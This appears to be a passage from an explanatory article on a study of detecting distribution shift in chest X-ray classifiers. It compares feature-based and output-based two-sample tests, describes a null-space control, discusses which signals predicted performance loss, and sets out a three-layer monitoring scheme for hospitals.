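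They altered 2,000 images from a reduced-size version of the NIH collection in 30 ways, using ten kinds of alteration at three strengths each. These included blur, noise, rotation, changes in brightness and a covered centre. They ran the models on both the unaltered and altered versions of every image, so any difference in performance came from the alteration.

The feature-based test applied MMD to 64 principal components of the features, and the output-based test applied it to the raw scores for the five findings. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones, using 999 shuffles.

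The researchers also built a control that could not do harm. They took v, the direction in which the reference features vary most, and removed the part of it that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The symbol ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse. With W = [1 0] and v = (3, 4), the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which does not affect the output. The team added v_null at three sizes to the features of every image, in both models.

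The feature-based test raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output-based test raised none. No output changed by more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, and the Brier score stayed the same to nine decimal places. Measured by MMD, the shifts ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the image alterations for the same model, so they were not unusually large.

The feature-based test also missed some shifts. It detected none in six attempts when the researchers shifted the features only in directions that the 64 components leave out. Those shifts were harmless too, but the test could miss a harmful shift in those directions as well.

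Across the 30 image alterations and two models, the feature-based test raised an alarm in 58 of 60 cases (97%) and the output-based test in 31 (52%). On unaltered images, each test raised one or two alarms in 30 attempts per model, about as many as expected. Each test ran only once per case, on the same 200 altered images, so 97% is the share of alterations detected, not the power to detect any particular one.

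Many of those alarms did not indicate harm. In 22 of the 60 cases, the predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies after the alteration. The feature-based test missed only two of the 60 cases, so at least 20 of its alarms occurred when calibration had improved.

Real changes to images probably affect the models' predictions more than the control did. For a typical alteration, about 13% of the squared change in the features lay in the five directions that affect predictions for the five findings, compared with 0.5% for a change in a random direction. The other 87% lay in the null space, so most of the change that the feature-based test could measure was irrelevant to those predictions.

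### Which signals predicted the harm

An alarm is only on or off, so Badea and colleagues also tested whether the size of each signal predicted the size of the harm. They fitted a straight line relating one signal to the harm, using nine kinds of alteration and one model. They then used the line to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other model, and repeated this with each kind held out and with the two models swapped. The baseline didn't use the signal and always predicted the average harm from the nine training kinds.

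The shift in the mean predicted probability was the best signal for the Brier score. Its predictions were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for the baseline, which ignores the images. MMD on the features did worse than the baseline, with predictions off by 0.0164. Three signals, all from the models' outputs, did significantly better than both the baseline and a prediction based on the alteration's strength.

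Even the best signal was imprecise. The models' normal Brier score was 0.056, so an average error of 0.0068 is about 12% of it.

The ranking of the signals changed with the performance measure. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 mean a smaller error than the baseline. F1 here measures the models' yes-or-no answers at fixed thresholds.

| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
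|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in mean raw score | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on raw scores | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Shift in mean features | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| High-error selector | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

MMD on the features was best for AUROC, but MMD on the probabilities was nearly as good and, unlike MMD on the features, also beat the baseline for the Brier score. The researchers stress that no signal came first on every measure. Still, MMD on the probabilities would be a reasonable candidate for a hospital that wanted one signal for several measures.

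### Why the measure matters

Suppose a shift raises every predicted probability by m. If the predictions were right on average before the shift, the Brier score rises by m². For a prediction p and an outcome y, the squared error becomes (p − y)² + 2m(p − y) + m², and the middle term averages zero. Raising every probability by 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the Brier score. AUROC stays the same because the patients' ranking does not change. The mean predicted probability is a good guide to this increase in error, but a change in it would be a false alarm for anyone who cared only about ranking.

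Suppose an alteration changes an ill patient's score from 0.8 to 0.2 and a healthy patient's from 0.2 to 0.8. The mean probability stays at 0.5, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0 and the Brier score rises from 0.04 to 0.64. The mean probability's success with the Brier score therefore depended on the alterations mostly moving scores up or down together, which other alterations might not do.

The mean probability ranked the alterations roughly in order of harm on all the measures, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.79. It failed to predict how much AUROC would fall.

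MMD on the features may have predicted AUROC losses mainly because it reflected the strength of the alteration. Heavier blur moves the features further and also mixes up more patients. When Badea and colleagues split the shift in the mean features into two parts, the part that cannot affect the outputs predicted AUROC losses slightly better (error ratio about 0.66) than the part that can (about 0.72). The first part cannot have caused the losses, so it must have been correlated with something that did. A real scanner might change the features a lot without a large loss of AUROC.

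### A second pair of models

The researchers repeated the work with two networks of different designs, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS. Both had learned their features from everyday photographs, and the researchers trained only the final layers, on 78,468 chest X-rays. The feature-based test detected 57 of 60 alterations, and the output-based test detected 36. The null-space control gave the same result as before, with six feature alarms and no output alarms.

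Most of the detected alterations did little harm to performance. The median rise in the Brier score was 0.0006 for one network and 0.0004 for the other.

The team also tried the opposite control, in which they changed the features only as much as needed to add the same amount to the raw scores for all five findings. The two larger changes worsened the Brier score in both networks. The output-based test detected the shift in all four cases, while the feature-based test detected it in none.

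A small change in the features can have a large effect on the outputs. If W = [10 0], an increase of 0.1 in the first feature raises the score by 1. Ordinary differences between patients could easily hide the change in the feature, but a rise of 1 in every patient's score is much easier to see.

With the first pair of models, the feature-based test detected five of the six output-shifting controls and the output-based test detected only three, so this reversal did not occur. Which test is more sensitive to such a change therefore depends on the model.

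The second pair also weakened the earlier finding that features cannot predict Brier harm, which only the first pair supports. The mean probability was again the best predictor of Brier harm, with an error ratio of 0.40, but MMD on the features now beat the baseline too, with a ratio of 0.59.

### How far the results reach

The null-space result is the most secure because it follows from algebra and does not depend on how good the models are. But it applies only to a given set of outputs. If the hospital updates the final layer or another program uses the same features, a change that had no effect on the original outputs may begin to matter.

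The predictions of harm are less well supported. All 30 alterations were artificial, and none changed the mix of patients, the prevalence of disease or the meaning of the labels. The three strengths of each alteration are also closely related, so the 60 cases are much less varied than 60 unrelated cases would be.

The two main models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on the full test collection, averaged over the five findings. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.75 in advance, but they kept the models and disclosed the decision. A better model might lose performance in a different pattern. The second pair reached 0.77, but the researchers planned that experiment only after analysing the first one.

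The significance tests covered only the Brier score. The AUROC and F1 results are descriptive, and small differences between signals may be due to chance.

The high-error selector was not tested fairly either. Its error estimators explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in the errors, and Badea and colleagues left out the sequential part of Amoukou and colleagues' method. They say the result is not evidence against that method.

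The labels are another source of uncertainty, because software extracted those in the NIH collection from radiologists' reports. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had radiologists at Cambridge label 650 chest X-rays from the images alone and, separately, from the written reports. They compared several models, including some from TorchXRayVision, and found that switching between the two sets of labels changed the models' AUROCs and which models ranked best. Whether an alteration counts as harmful could therefore also depend on who supplied the labels.

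### A layered response

Badea and colleagues propose monitoring in three layers. The first compares images or features to detect changes in equipment or patients. The second uses the model's outputs, or a tested predictor of its errors, to estimate whether the change is likely to affect the model's task. The third measures actual performance when correct labels arrive.

They advise against combining the layers' results by vote, because each layer tests for something different. If the features change and the outputs do not, staff should check the scanner settings, image processing and image routing, and leave the model running. Staff should have supporting evidence from the outputs or labels, or a rule agreed in advance, before they send cases for human review, recalibrate the model or withdraw it. The results from the second pair of models show that staff should test the outputs even when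 the features look stable.

Running the first two layers together takes little extra time. Once the model had processed the images, each signal in the study took about 6 milliseconds or less to compute for a batch of 200.

A pure concept shift triggers neither of the first two layers, so for the third layer a hospital needs labels for some randomly chosen images even in months without an alarm. In the example with the new limit for enlarged hearts, a random sample of 30 labelled images would contain at least one error 96% of the time. Because the model had made no errors before, one would be enough to prompt questions.

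Dolin and colleagues suggest using the labels to check which patients the model gets wrong, as well as how many. If a hospital sees equal numbers of men and women, and the error rate rises from 10% to 15% for women and falls from 10% to 5% for men, the overall rate stays at 10%. A two-sample test could detect this change by comparing the patients' features together with whether each prediction was right.

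Routine work can supply some of these labels. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues keep the corrected outlines that staff produce for three of their algorithms and use them to study the algorithms' mistakes. For four algorithms, radiologists can accept a result, reject it or send it for correction. These records also need checking, because a sudden peak in responses to one algorithm came from a new user who was responding to the wrong algorithm's results.

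The Mayo Clinic's experience also suggests checking, before any of the three layers, whether the algorithm is running at all. If the algorithm receives no images, a two-sample test has nothing to compare.

### What each view can take from the evidence

The null-space control supports investigating any detected shift, but not presuming that the model has failed. The feature-based test correctly detected a change in the data, but that change did not lead to more errors. This fits Koch and colleagues' proposal, in which an alarm prompts an investigation and the model can stay in use. But that investigation begins only when a test detects a shift, and the second pair of models shows that a feature-based test can miss a change that makes the predictions worse.

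The evidence for tracking the size of a shift is mixed. MMD on the features was the best predictor of AUROC losses in the first pair of models. But a threshold on size would not have screened out the six inert controls. They all ranked at or above the 60th percentile of the alterations by size, so a threshold set at the median alteration would have flagged all of them. A hospital that tracks size should therefore also track the outputs.

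A clinic that wants alarms only for harmful shifts first has to define what counts as harm. A monitor based on the mean predicted probability could suit a clinic that acts on predicted risks but mislead one that uses the model only to rank patients for review. The clinic would also have to test the monitor on shifts for which it has labels, preferably real shifts rather than simulated ones, before treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that other shifts are harmless.
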